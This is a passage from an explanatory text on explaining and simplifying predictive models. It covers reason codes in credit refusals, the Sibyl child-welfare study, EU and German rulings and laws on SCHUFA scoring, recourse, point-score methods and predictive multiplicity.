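| Average of all applicants | 60 | 45 | 30 | 135 |
| Shortfall | 20 | **25** | 15 | 60 |
| Average of applicants just above the pass mark | 55 | 25 | 22 | 102 |
| Shortfall | **15** | 5 | 7 | 27 |

Credit use is the main reason for the refusal when this applicant is compared with all applicants. When the comparison is with applicants just above the pass mark, payment history is the main reason and credit use is the least important of the three, because those applicants use almost as much of their credit as this one does.

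American rules allow both answers. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official commentary on it. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* lists both comparisons as acceptable ways to choose the reasons for a refusal, along with any method that gives substantially similar results. It doesn't require the lender to name the comparison it used. Two lenders with identical scorecards and identical applicants could therefore both follow the rules and send letters with different first reasons.

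The second comparison seems closer to what a refused applicant means by "why?", because it measures how far the applicant fell short of people who barely qualified. But it still uses an average of those people. This applicant could also pass by gaining about 25 points on credit use alone, although the letter would list credit use last. With three features, the lender could name them all, and the choice of comparison group would affect only their order, but with forty, that choice determines which reasons the applicant is given.

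### Contributions on the screen: the Sibyl study

The most detailed account of professionals working with contributions comes from Larimer County, Colorado, where teams of social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a year of work with these teams while the county was introducing a risk score. The score came from a LASSO regression, a linear model fitted with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero. Its 461 features included the ages of the child and parents, earlier referrals and past court cases. The model predicted how likely the child was to be removed from home within two years, and the result was shown on a scale of 1 to 20.

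The teams normally spend five to ten minutes on a case, much of it weighing the factors that raise the risk to a child against those that lower it. In a simulated session, 19 social workers and supervisors formed three teams, and each team decided seven to nine past cases with the score in front of them. They tended to ignore the score when it contradicted their own view. One team was surprised by how low a score was but did not reconsider its decision. Its members also said they didn't know enough about what the score meant to use it accurately, and wished they knew how the model had arrived at it. Another team went back over a family's history to look for a reason for a high score.

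Sibyl, the tool the researchers built in response, lists the factors in a case with a bar for each one's contribution. Red bars pointing right mark factors that raise the score, and blue bars pointing left mark factors that lower it. Early on, the researchers learned to write "factor" instead of "feature". They also avoided "positive contribution", because a data scientist would take it to mean a higher score and a social worker would take it to mean good news. Sibyl uses "risk factors" and "protective factors" instead, the terms the teams already used.

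The reference case here is the average *referred* child. In one of the study's examples, a child's two earlier referrals lower the score because the average referred child has had more. A screener might well regard two earlier referrals as a warning sign, and they would be one compared with children who have never been reported. The label "protective" doesn't make clear that the comparison is with the average referred child.

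SHAP, a widely used program for Shapley values, calculated the contributions. Sibyl also had screens for trying out changes to a case, for seeing the model's most important factors overall, and for seeing the typical factor values of past cases with a given score. A fifth screen, which showed similar past cases, was not part of the formal test. The social workers objected that deciding a case by its resemblance to an earlier one leads to bias and self-fulfilling prophecies.

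In the test, 13 screeners completed 73 case analyses. The case descriptions were real reports with changed names, and the researchers generated artificial data for the factors. After each case, the screeners marked which screens had helped:

| Screen | Marked as helpful by screeners |
|---|---|
| Contributions in this case | 91.8% |
| Factor values of past cases with the same score | 20.5% |
| Trying out changes to the case | 16.4% |
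| Most important factors overall | 0% |

The gap is too wide to dismiss, but the contributions had the advantage of being the default screen, and people with a few minutes per case may not open a second one. The figures are also the screeners' own opinions. Zytek and colleagues did not measure whether the decisions got better.

The comments are a reason to be careful about what "helpful" means. The screeners' most common reason for trusting a score was that it agreed with their own judgement. Some also cited the number of factors on the list, such as "very few risk factors". Counting factors is a poor guide to a weighted sum, since one large contribution can outweigh ten small ones. A separate group of 12 data and social scientists, with no experience of child welfare, reported using the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for the screeners.

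### Faults that the screeners found

The first version of Sibyl listed every factor in the model, including many with weights at or near zero. Screeners asked to see only those that mattered, so the later version shows ten by default and has a button for the rest.

Age caused a subtler problem. The model contained the child's age as a number and also a set of yes-or-no factors, such as whether the child was under one year old or between one and three. As an invented illustration, take a six-month-old baby and these weights:

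| Factor | Weight | Baby | Average referred child | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age in years | 0.02 | 0.5 | 7 | −0.13 |
| Under 1 year old | 0.60 | 1 | 0.10 | +0.54 |
| Between 1 and 3 years old | −0.10 | 0 | 0.20 | +0.02 |

A screener would see the baby's age as a protective factor in one row and a risk factor in another. The third row shows the baby at slightly higher risk for *not* being a toddler. Each row is correct, but together they are confusing. Zytek and colleagues fixed this by merging the linked factors and adding their contributions, which here gives +0.43 for "age: under 1 year". Contributions are additive, so merging them loses nothing.

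The screen for trying out changes had a form of the same fault. It let a user change a child's age without changing the age group, so the child could be both nine years old and under one. Screeners also found "true" and "false" hard to read beside a factor, so the later version turns each one into a plain statement, such as "child does not have siblings".

A screener noticed a long blue bar, indicating lower predicted risk, for a case in which two parents' dates of birth were missing, and could not imagine how that would protect a child. The contribution may still have been calculated correctly. If the county had removed fewer children from families with incomplete records, perhaps because it knew less about them, the regression would have learned a negative weight for a missing date. Clearer wording would not help, because the screener already understood the statement. The county could remove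 the feature and refit the model, or label the feature as a gap in the records, but Zytek and colleagues report no fix.

They conclude that understandable factors may matter more to users than a simple model. Their evidence supports this, since a trained social worker could not make sense of one result even though the model was a linear regression and the display showed each factor's contribution accurately.

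### Reasons for a refused applicant in the United States

Screeners can dispute a score because they also have the case file, but a refused borrower usually has only a letter. In the United States, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Lawyers call the letter an *adverse-action notice*, and lenders state the reasons in it as *reason codes*, which are short standard statements of the factors that counted against the applicant.

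The CFPB commentary sets these conditions for the reasons:

- They must be the principal reasons and must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one that the applicant will find puzzling. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the notice has to give the age of the car.
- No fixed number applies, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help.
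- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

The rules thus put faithfulness to the model ahead of plausibility, so a lender can't replace a strange reason with one that sounds better. But the rules require very little detail. The invented lender could write only "proportion of credit limit in use", without mentioning the applicant's 60%, the average of 40% or the cut-off of 0.30.

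The notice must also give the reasons for the decision, not just for the model's score. If an applicant passes the scorecard but a loan officer refuses them after reading the file, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If the score is borderline and the officer's assessment decides the outcome, the lender must give reasons from both. If a rule refuses everyone with a recent bankruptcy, the lender must state that reason separately. An explanation program attached to the scorecard would miss the officer's reasons and the bankruptcy rule.

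Applicants may get a second list. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that used a credit score must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of credit enquiries is among them. The CFPB does not accept this list as a substitute for the lender's own reasons. The bureau's score and the lender's decision come from different calculations, so the two lists can differ even when both are correct.

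### The right to an explanation in the European Union

European law on explaining decisions starts from data protection. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years it was unclear how much that required. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) gave its main answer on 27 February 2025, in a dispute about a phone contract that cost €10 a month.

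According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. When she asked the agency to explain, it sent her a score and said that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. This information suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

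An expert appointed by the Viennese court proposed requiring the agency to disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to list scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation against them.

The CJEU set a different standard, under which a person has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. Sending only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard. The company must still explain the result when the calculation is complex. The CJEU suggested that it could do so by telling the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result.

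The CJEU's test is whether the person can understand the explanation, and few applicants can turn log-odds into a probability. This weakens the claim that a regression explains itself. The invented lender's formula is simple, and a court might accept it with a few words of commentary, but a before-and-after comparison for the applicant's own case would fit the ruling better than a table of weights.

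Trade secrets don't justify a flat refusal either. If a company considers part of the explanation secret, it must give that part to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access wherever a trade secret was at stake.

The right applies only to automated decisions, and a credit bureau can object that the bank made the decision. The CJEU had addressed this objection in 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the bank relies on it heavily. An applicant still had to show that the bank had done so, which is hard to do from outside.

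Germany's Federal Court of Justice made this easier on 21 October 2026, in four further cases against SCHUFA. As Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026) reports, an applicant now needs to show only that SCHUFA sent a company their score and that the company turned them down at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive. SCHUFA can rebut the presumption, according to *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* (2026), and people who are merely curious about their score cannot rely on the ruling. The court sent all four cases back for new findings. It also indicated that SCHUFA's replies from 2023 would not be enough if the right applies. Those replies listed scores, rating levels and probabilities in a table and referred to a website for the rest.

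### Germany's new scoring law and SCHUFA's new score

A new German law on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, took effect on 20 November 2026. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), the parliamentary committee report from April, contains the text that the committee recommended. On request, a company that calculates such scores must disclose:

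1. the personal data and criteria it used,
2. the relative weights of the criteria that influenced the score most,
3. how informative the particular score is, and
4. the scores it produced and who received them.

The third item is unusual because it covers the uncertainty of the result as well as its origin. People can also contest a decision based on the score, state their case and have a human decide. The law bans certain inputs, including age, sex, name, address data, social-media data and payments into and out of bank accounts.

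SCHUFA had already redesigned its main score. The bureau holds data on around 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population, and its old score used some 250 secret criteria, according to *Neuer Schufa-Score*, an article on the news site netzpolitik.org. The new score, which consumers have been able to see since March 2026, uses twelve. SCHUFA gives points for each criterion and adds them up to a total between 100 and 999, so anyone can check the addition.

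A person's oldest credit card, for example, earns 0 points if it is less than six months old and the maximum of 81 if it is at least 15 years old. A person with no enquiries or new contracts for current accounts and credit cards in the past twelve months gets the maximum of 117 points, and a person with three or more gets 0, though several within 28 days count as one. A clean payment record is worth up to 264 points, according to Expatica.

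This explains how the model calculates about as well as any explanation can, but complaints continued. The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) analysed cases that its advice centres recorded between March and May 2026. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) describes people whose rating fell at the changeover although their finances had not changed. One man had more than €300,000 in accessible savings and no debts, but a score of 695. Others asked what their home had to do with their finances, or why a long history with credit cards should count in their favour.

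Most of these questions are about the world, and a list of points can't answer them. The list shows that a new card gets no points, but not whether people with new cards really default more often, or why. It also can't explain why someone's new score is lower than their old one, because that would require the old formula too. vzbv chose striking cases and says they can't show how common such problems are, but they do show that people can know their points and still not understand their score.

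The reference case is a problem here too, because someone who sees 0 out of 81 will naturally compare themselves with a perfect score. A 22-year-old who complained to vzbv about losing points for a short history could not have held a credit card for 15 years. He might have lost no points if he had been compared with other people in their early twenties. The new law forbids using a person's age, but it does not explicitly forbid using the age of their credit card, which increases as they get older. Time at the current address is also one of the twelve criteria. It is an open question whether this counts as banned address data, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* (2026), a press text from a company that publishes guides to credit scoring.

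Many refusals still depend on the older scores. SCHUFA says in *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* that around 25% of the companies that used its industry scores have moved to the new one, and that it expects about half of all customers to use it by the end of 2026. UA.News' *Schufa to update old credit scores under new data protection rules* (2026), citing *Der Spiegel*, reports that the old scores are to disappear by the end of 2028. Until then, an applicant may study the published points of the new score while the bank bases its decision on an old one.

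### Recourse: what would have changed the decision

The CJEU's suggestion to explain how different data would have changed the result leads to *recourse*, meaning a change that a person could make to get a different decision. For a linear or logistic model, one division is enough to find it:

change needed in a feature = (score at the cut-off − present score) ÷ weight

The invented lender's cut-off of 0.30 corresponds to log-odds of −0.847, and the refused applicant is at −0.4. The change needed in credit use is therefore (−0.847 + 0.4) ÷ 0.3, or about −1.5 tenths. Cutting credit use from 60% of the limit to 45% just gets the applicant through:

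| Applicant's situation | Log-odds | Probability of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missed payment, 60% of limit in use | −0.40 | 0.401 | Refuse |
| One missed payment, 50% of limit in use | −0.70 | 0.332 | Refuse |
| One missed payment, 45% of limit in use | −0.85 | 0.299 | Grant |
| No missed payments, 60% of limit in use | −1.20 | 0.231 | Grant |

The change in the last row would also reverse the decision, but an applicant can't undo a payment they missed last year. The missed payment therefore helps explain the refusal without offering recourse. A notice that lists "payment history" first may be accurate and still give the applicant nothing they can act on.

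If the lender counts only the past two years, the applicant can wait until the missed payment no longer counts. If the record is wrong, the GDPR entitles them to have it corrected, though this can be hard in practice. In a case reported by vzbv, a man told his advice centre that SCHUFA would correct the age of his address only if he paid for an official certificate of registration.

Reducing credit use also can't help every applicant. An applicant with two missed payments would have to reduce their credit use to 18% of the limit. With three, the probability of default is 0.35 even if the applicant uses no credit, so no change in credit use would help. The lender can calculate this in a second and would include it in an honest explanation.

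### Why a better score need not mean a lower risk

Say the refused applicant owes €2,400 on a credit limit of €4,000. They could reach 45% in several ways:

| What the applicant does | Debt on the card | Credit limit | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repays €600 from spare income | €1,800 | €4,000 | They owe less |
| Repays €600 from their emergency savings | €1,800 | €4,000 | They have less to fall back on |
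| Borrows €600 from a relative to repay the card | €1,800 | €4,000 | They owe the same in total |
| Gets the card company to raise the limit | €2,400 | €5,340 | They owe the same and can borrow more |

The model gives each of these applicants a probability of just under 0.30, but only the first has clearly become a safer borrower. The weight on credit use came from past applicants, most of whom were not trying to reach a particular percentage. Those with low use may more often have had a steady income or careful habits, and an applicant does not gain either by repaying €600 out of savings.

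The Larimer County screeners saw this risk in Sibyl. They had asked what could change to reduce a child's risk, but the model could not show this because it had not learned causes. When they saw the screen for trying out changes, they worried that colleagues would read it as a recommendation. They thought it more suitable for supervisors reviewing decisions afterwards. Zytek and colleagues also found that such what-if displays made people more likely to treat the model as an account of cause and effect.

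For the lender, the danger is that applicants learn to manipulate the score. According to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Schufa öffnet Blackbox*, SCHUFA long justified its secrecy by arguing that people could do this if the score were fully transparent. The argument has some force, because if enough applicants raise their limits before applying, low credit use will stop identifying safe borrowers and the lender will have to fit the model again. But it supports secrecy no more than it supports choosing features that are hard to change without also changing the risk. Payment history, for example, is a better choice than recent card applications, because a clean record is difficult to fake and anyone can put off applying for a new card.

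Applicants can also bear the cost. Some of the people in vzbv's cases felt they had to avoid switching to a cheaper bank account or electricity supplier in case it lowered their score. They may have paid more each month to appear more reliable, which would have left them less money to repay debts.

A lender can avoid most of this by being careful about tense. "If you had been using 45% of your limit when you applied, we would have approved the loan" is a fact about the model and the cut-off, and the applicant can check it. "Reduce your use to 45% and we will approve the loan" is a promise that holds only if the lender keeps the same model and cut-off until the applicant returns and nothing else in their record changes. A lender that wants to make this promise should give it an expiry date.

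## Choosing a model that needs less explanation

In Larimer County, the researchers shortened the list of factors on the social workers' screens but left all 461 features in the risk model. An analyst can also build a simpler model, so that there is less to explain.

An *interpretable model* is simple enough for people to follow its calculation directly. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that organisations should use such models for serious decisions instead of building complex ones and explaining them afterwards. People usually explain a complex model with a *surrogate model*, a simple model fitted to imitate it. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the surrogate misdescribes the complex model in the other 10%, and someone looking at a single case can't tell whether it is one of them.

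A surrogate can also match a model's outputs but give the wrong reasons for them. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula, to predict reoffending. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found an effect of race, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Its formula seems to be nonlinear, and race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a linear surrogate could attribute part of their effect to race. An interpretable model needs no surrogate, although its weights can still mislead readers about the world, as happens with suppressor variables.

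### Why a simple model can often be found

Following Rudin's advice would reduce accuracy if simple models predicted much worse, and the statistician Leo Breiman thought they generally did. In his 2001 paper on the subject, Breiman also noted that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the *Rashomon effect*, after a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that when there are many good models, some of them are likely to be simple.

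The argument starts from noise, meaning that people with identical records can have different outcomes. No formula can therefore get every case right, and many come close to the best achievable accuracy. Noise also leads flexible models to learn chance patterns that fail on new cases, which gives analysts a reason to choose simpler models. Simple functions can often approximate complex ones, so a smooth curve may predict nearly as well as one with small wiggles. A large enough set of good models will then include the smooth curve.

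Choosing a simpler model works only if outcomes are noisy and the available simple models perform nearly as well as the complex ones. Outcomes in image recognition aren't noisy, because a photo of a chair always shows a chair, and very complex neural networks dominate that field.

The argument depends mostly on the need for a close approximation, which nearly assumes the conclusion. The risk of reoffending, for example, falls with age and then levels off, so a model with a single weight for age may predict badly however noisy the data are. Rudin accepts this, and suggests that Breiman found simple models weak because he was thinking of plain regressions and decision trees that the computers of the 1980s could not optimise. Analysts can't tell in advance whether a simple model will be good enough, so they have to fit both kinds and compare them. In 2018 Rudin proposed requiring organisations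 that introduce a complex model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A stricter version would ban the complex model whenever an interpretable one performs equally well.

In an early example from credit scoring, Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at the American company Fair Isaac, told Breiman in a published comment that models with 27 to 36 features performed equally well on test data. His scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman considered this an exception.

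Rudin had a similar experience when predicting failures in New York's electricity grid. The algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, but engineers could read the simple models and point out problems in the data. Correcting those problems improved the predictions significantly.

### Shorter lists, rules and curves

The most direct way to simplify a model is to use fewer features. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about a person. If staff enter each fact wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms contain at least one error, compared with 5% of forms with only five facts. A short list also makes omissions easier to notice. COMPAS doesn't take into account how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

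A *rule list* replaces the weighted sum with a few conditions in a fixed order. Rudin gives this one, which predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
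4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS found the list by minimising the share of past cases the list got wrong plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, a rule stays only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list's error rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

Anyone can find the rule that applied, but finding the shortest correct reason takes more thought. A 30-year-old man with five prior offences reaches the third rule after failing to meet the first two, but his age is irrelevant because everyone with more than three offences gets the same prediction. *No silver bullet* argues that, because of such redundancy, even rule lists and decision trees need a program to find reasons with nothing superfluous, though it adds that such programs are fast. A rule list's predictions can also change abruptly.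 For a man with no prior offences, the prediction changes from "arrest" to "no arrest" on his 21st birthday.

An *additive model* keeps the sum but replaces each weight with a curve:

log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

A loan officer finds the applicant's credit use along the bottom of a graph and reads its contribution to the prediction from the height of the curve, which might be flat up to 50% of the limit and steep after that. The model still adds the contributions together, so the methods for explaining a single case also work here, but correlated features cause the same difficulties.

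### Building a point score and using it by hand

A point score is a weighted sum with small whole-number weights. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) describes the classical method of fitting a regression, rescaling its weights and rounding them. The invented lender's weights are 0.8 for a missed payment and 0.3 for each tenth of the credit limit in use. Dividing both by 0.3 gives 2.67 and 1, which round to 3 points and 1 point. The refused applicant, with one missed payment and 60% of the limit in use, has 9 points. If the lender refuses everyone with 8 or more points, it makes the same decisions as before whenever credit use is a whole number of tenths.

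Rounding can also ruin a score. If the lender wants a missed payment to be worth one point, it has to divide by 0.8 instead. Each tenth of the limit is then worth 0.375 points, which rounds to zero, so credit use no longer affects the score.

Newer programs avoid this by searching for whole numbers from the start. RiskSLIM, which Rudin helped develop, works roughly as follows:

1. The analyst turns the features into yes-or-no conditions, such as "two or more prior arrests".
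2. The program may give each condition any whole number of points from −10 to 10, including zero.
3. It judges each possible set of points on past cases by this total, where λ is the price of including one more condition:

   average of −log(probability given to the actual outcome) + λ × number of conditions with non-zero points

4. It looks for the set with the lowest total. With 20 conditions there are about 3 × 10²⁶ possible sets, so the program has to rule out large groups of them without trying each one.

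The average in step 3 is the negative log-likelihood of an ordinary logistic regression, divided by the number of cases. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) explains that the points must be small whole numbers because these are easier to add by hand.

One score that RiskSLIM produced predicts arrest within three years of release from prison:

| Condition | Points |
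|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | +1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | +1 |
| Prior arrest under a local ordinance | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Total points | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none of them under a local ordinance, gets one point for the arrests and one for age, for a total of 2 and a risk of 73.1%. At 25, the same person would have 1 point and a risk of 50%. The risks come from the logistic formula, with log-odds equal to the total minus 1, so each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

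The drawback of this convenience is that only six different risks are possible. If software does the adding, as in many hospitals, larger and more varied numbers are no harder to use and may give better predictions. Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, choose the points by how useful the resulting decisions are across a range of cut-offs, so the fitting takes into account how harmful mistakes are. Only experiments can show whether people decide better with a score they can add up themselves.

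### What simplicity costs in accuracy

The best-known evidence for simple models concerns COMPAS. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a linear model with two features was nearly equivalent to COMPAS, which uses 137. The two features were age and number of prior convictions, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). A replication, *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, found that COMPAS was 65% accurate, the researchers' own logistic regression was 68% accurate, and participants who received feedback on their answers were 64% accurate.

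This comparison did more to discredit COMPAS than to support simple models. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS without any standard machine-learning method, and that its documentation suggests people could follow its formula if the company published it. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how simple models perform against the best complex ones.

Recent benchmarks test that more directly, and additive models do well in them. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an additive model had an AUC of 0.8430. CatBoost, a gradient-boosting program, reached 0.8439, and TabICL, a neural network trained in advance to make predictions from tables, reached 0.8440. The additive model scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took about 19 minutes.

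Additive models can be large, though. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six methods on 40 data sets, 16 of them synthetic. The explainable boosting machine, a popular additive model, ranked level with the best boosted trees, but it had an average of 2,278 components on real data. That is too many for a person to check one by one, even if each curve is readable as a graph. Two smaller models, with roughly 100 components each, scored 0.6 to 1.4 AUC points lower.

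Linear models lose more accuracy than some other interpretable models, especially when the target is a quantity. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real data sets, without a complex model for comparison. On the 137 regression data sets, the explainable boosting machine came first and linear models were near the bottom. On the 79 classification data sets, the performance of logistic regression was hard to distinguish from that of most other methods. A hospital that predicts how many nights patients will stay may therefore lose more accuracy by using a linear model than a lender that sorts applicants into two groups.

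Even in classification, a linear model sometimes performs much worse than a more complex one. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models by F1 score, a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1. On one data set, logistic regression scored 0.701 and the boosted-tree program XGBoost scored 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.476 and XGBoost scored 0.942. A decision tree scored 0.844 on that second data set, so if the tree was small enough to read, a readable model could close much of the gap.

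Credit data show the same split. Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *FINDR*, compared logistic regression with a neural network on eight public data sets. On six of them the network was at most 1.7 AUC points better, and on two of those six it was slightly worse. On Taiwanese credit-card data it was 5.5 points better. On Give Me Some Credit, a set of 150,000 applicants, its AUC was 0.856, compared with 0.669 for logistic regression.

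The linear model did worse even though loan defaults are noisy. A bank's scorecard would probably have lost by less, because scorecards usually split a feature such as income into bands with separate points. The bands let a scorecard follow a curve, while this regression fitted one straight line per numerical feature. The researchers did not test an additive model.

A linear model can gain an advantage when it moves to a new setting. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares a linear model with a flexible one that has learned the same straight-line pattern plus a curve. Suppose a new hospital has the same straight-line pattern but the curve is only 40% as strong. The flexible model is off by 60% of the original curve and the linear model by 40%, so their squared errors are 0.36 and 0.16 on the same scale. The flexible model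 is more accurate if the curve keeps more than half its strength. This result depends on the straight-line pattern staying the same, which it may not. Epic's first sepsis model was a logistic regression, and its accuracy still varied widely between hospitals.

### Equally good models that disagree about people

The Rashomon effect also means that two equally good models can make different predictions for the same person, each with its own accurate explanation.

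In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) measured how often this can happen in eight data sets on rearrest or failure to appear in court. For each data set, they compared the linear classifier that made the fewest errors with every linear classifier whose error rate was at most one percentage point higher. *Ambiguity* is the share of people whose prediction at least one of these alternatives would reverse. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that could change if the court switched to a single alternative.

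On the COMPAS data for any rearrest, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. Across the eight data sets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. On the COMPAS data for violent crime, ambiguity also differed by race, with the choice of model affecting 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people.

The reasons changed along with the predictions. These are some of the weights of three classifiers for the COMPAS data, where only the relative sizes within a column matter:

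| | Best model | Rival with the same error | Rival that changes most predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 25 or under | +0.5 | +10.3 | +7.7 |
| Aged 46 or over | −16.4 | −9.9 | −7.8 |
| Two or more prior offences | +16.4 | +19.8 | +7.4 |
| Charge is a misdemeanour | −0.2 | −0.2 | −7.5 |
| Error on new cases | 33.4% | 33.4% | 34.5% |

The best model predicts that one person in the data will be rearrested, while both rival models predict that the person won't be. A lawyer who read the best model would conclude that being 25 or under hardly matters, but it is one of the larger factors in a rival model that is just as accurate.

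Models have so much room to disagree because noise raises their error rates. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no prediction, one of them must be wrong, so the share of disagreements can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Two models that are each wrong about a third of the time could disagree on up to about two-thirds of people, while two that are each wrong 2% of the time could disagree on at most 4%. The noise that makes a simple model easy to find therefore also makes its individual predictions easier to dispute.

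The measured rates are worst cases, because Marx and colleagues searched for a rival model that would reverse the prediction for each person. They also fitted 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties, which is closer to what an ordinary analyst might do. Among these models, ambiguity was 10% and discrepancy 7%. The problem also affects complex models. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) compared 100 neural networks with similar losses and found conflicting predictions for 38% of cases in the COMPAS data and 50% in another data set.

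Adding a further criterion may not narrow the choice to one model. When Marx and colleagues used a fairness measure to choose among similarly accurate models on the COMPAS data, 102 were still nearly as good as each other. They recommend reporting conflicts alongside the error rate, and suggest that an organisation might give people with conflicting predictions the favourable one, or not use the model at all. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends the measures to risk estimates, which conflict if they differ by more than a chosen amount. If a model made no prediction in conflicting cases, ambiguity would be the share of cases left to people, so an ambiguity of 44% would leave them nearly half.

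A lender's refusal notice can correctly list the reasons for its model's decision even when an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. The lender's choice of model is then part of why the applicant was refused, but no reason code covers it.

### Readable weights beside a neural network

When a linear model predicts too poorly, an analyst can keep its weights and add a neural network for what they miss. Medina-Olivares and colleagues built such a hybrid, called findr:

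log-odds = weighted sum of the features + output of a neural network

A network can also represent straight-line effects, so without restrictions the split between the weighted sum of the inputs and the network would be arbitrary. Findr removes from the network's internal features everything that a weighted sum of the inputs could reproduce. The weighted sum then captures all straight-line effects, leaving the curves and interactions to the network.

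The researchers also measured how much of the variation in the log-odds comes from the weights:

| Data set | AUC of logistic regression | AUC of findr | Variation due to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Loan | 0.589 | 0.597 | 98% |
| South German Credit | 0.818 | 0.823 | 96% |
| PAKDD 2010 | 0.582 | 0.587 | 95% |
| MyHome Loan | 0.615 | 0.616 | 94% |
| Vehicle Car Loan | 0.631 | 0.641 | 81% |
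| UK Credit | 0.712 | 0.722 | 75% |
| Taiwan Credit Default | 0.722 | 0.774 | 53% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.669 | 0.850 | 40% |

Where findr barely improves on logistic regression, the weights explain nearly all of the variation, and a lender could simply use the regression. Where the hybrid is much more accurate, the weights leave about half or more of the variation unexplained. A loan officer who received only the weights for Give Me Some Credit would have a readable but seriously incomplete account of the score.

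Even the sign of a weight can be unreliable. The researchers moved each feature in the direction that its weight associates with higher risk and checked whether the full model's log-odds fell instead. For one feature in the Taiwanese data, they fell in 47% of cases, so the sign of that weight was little better than chance at predicting how the change would affect an individual applicant's log-odds.

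The results for decisions looked more reassuring. At a cut-off of 0.50, using the weights alone would have changed 8.4% of decisions in the Taiwanese data, 3.4% in Give Me Some Credit and almost none in UK Credit. But only 4% of the UK borrowers defaulted, and if hardly anyone scores above 0.50, the two versions will agree on almost every decision even when their scores differ. A lender would need to repeat the check at its own cut-off.

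*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) fits one linear model to a neural network's predictions for all past cases. For each new case, it uses the network to find the most similar past cases and fits a linear correction to them. The combined weights produce the final prediction, so each feature's contribution is exact. Across 386 benchmark tests, the method was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the neural network alone, and it beat CatBoost in 266.

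However, the weights now differ between applicants. If a missed payment counts for more in one application than in another, the loan officer can see both weights but not why the network matched the two applicants with different past borrowers. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions do not explain how the features influenced that selection.

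## Testing whether explanations improve people's decisions

A loan officer who can follow every step of a model's calculation won't necessarily make better decisions with it. Neither the study of Larimer County's screeners nor the survey of the bank's AI staff measured whether people made better decisions. Measuring this requires an experiment in which people decide with and without the explanation, or records of real decisions that allow a similar comparison.

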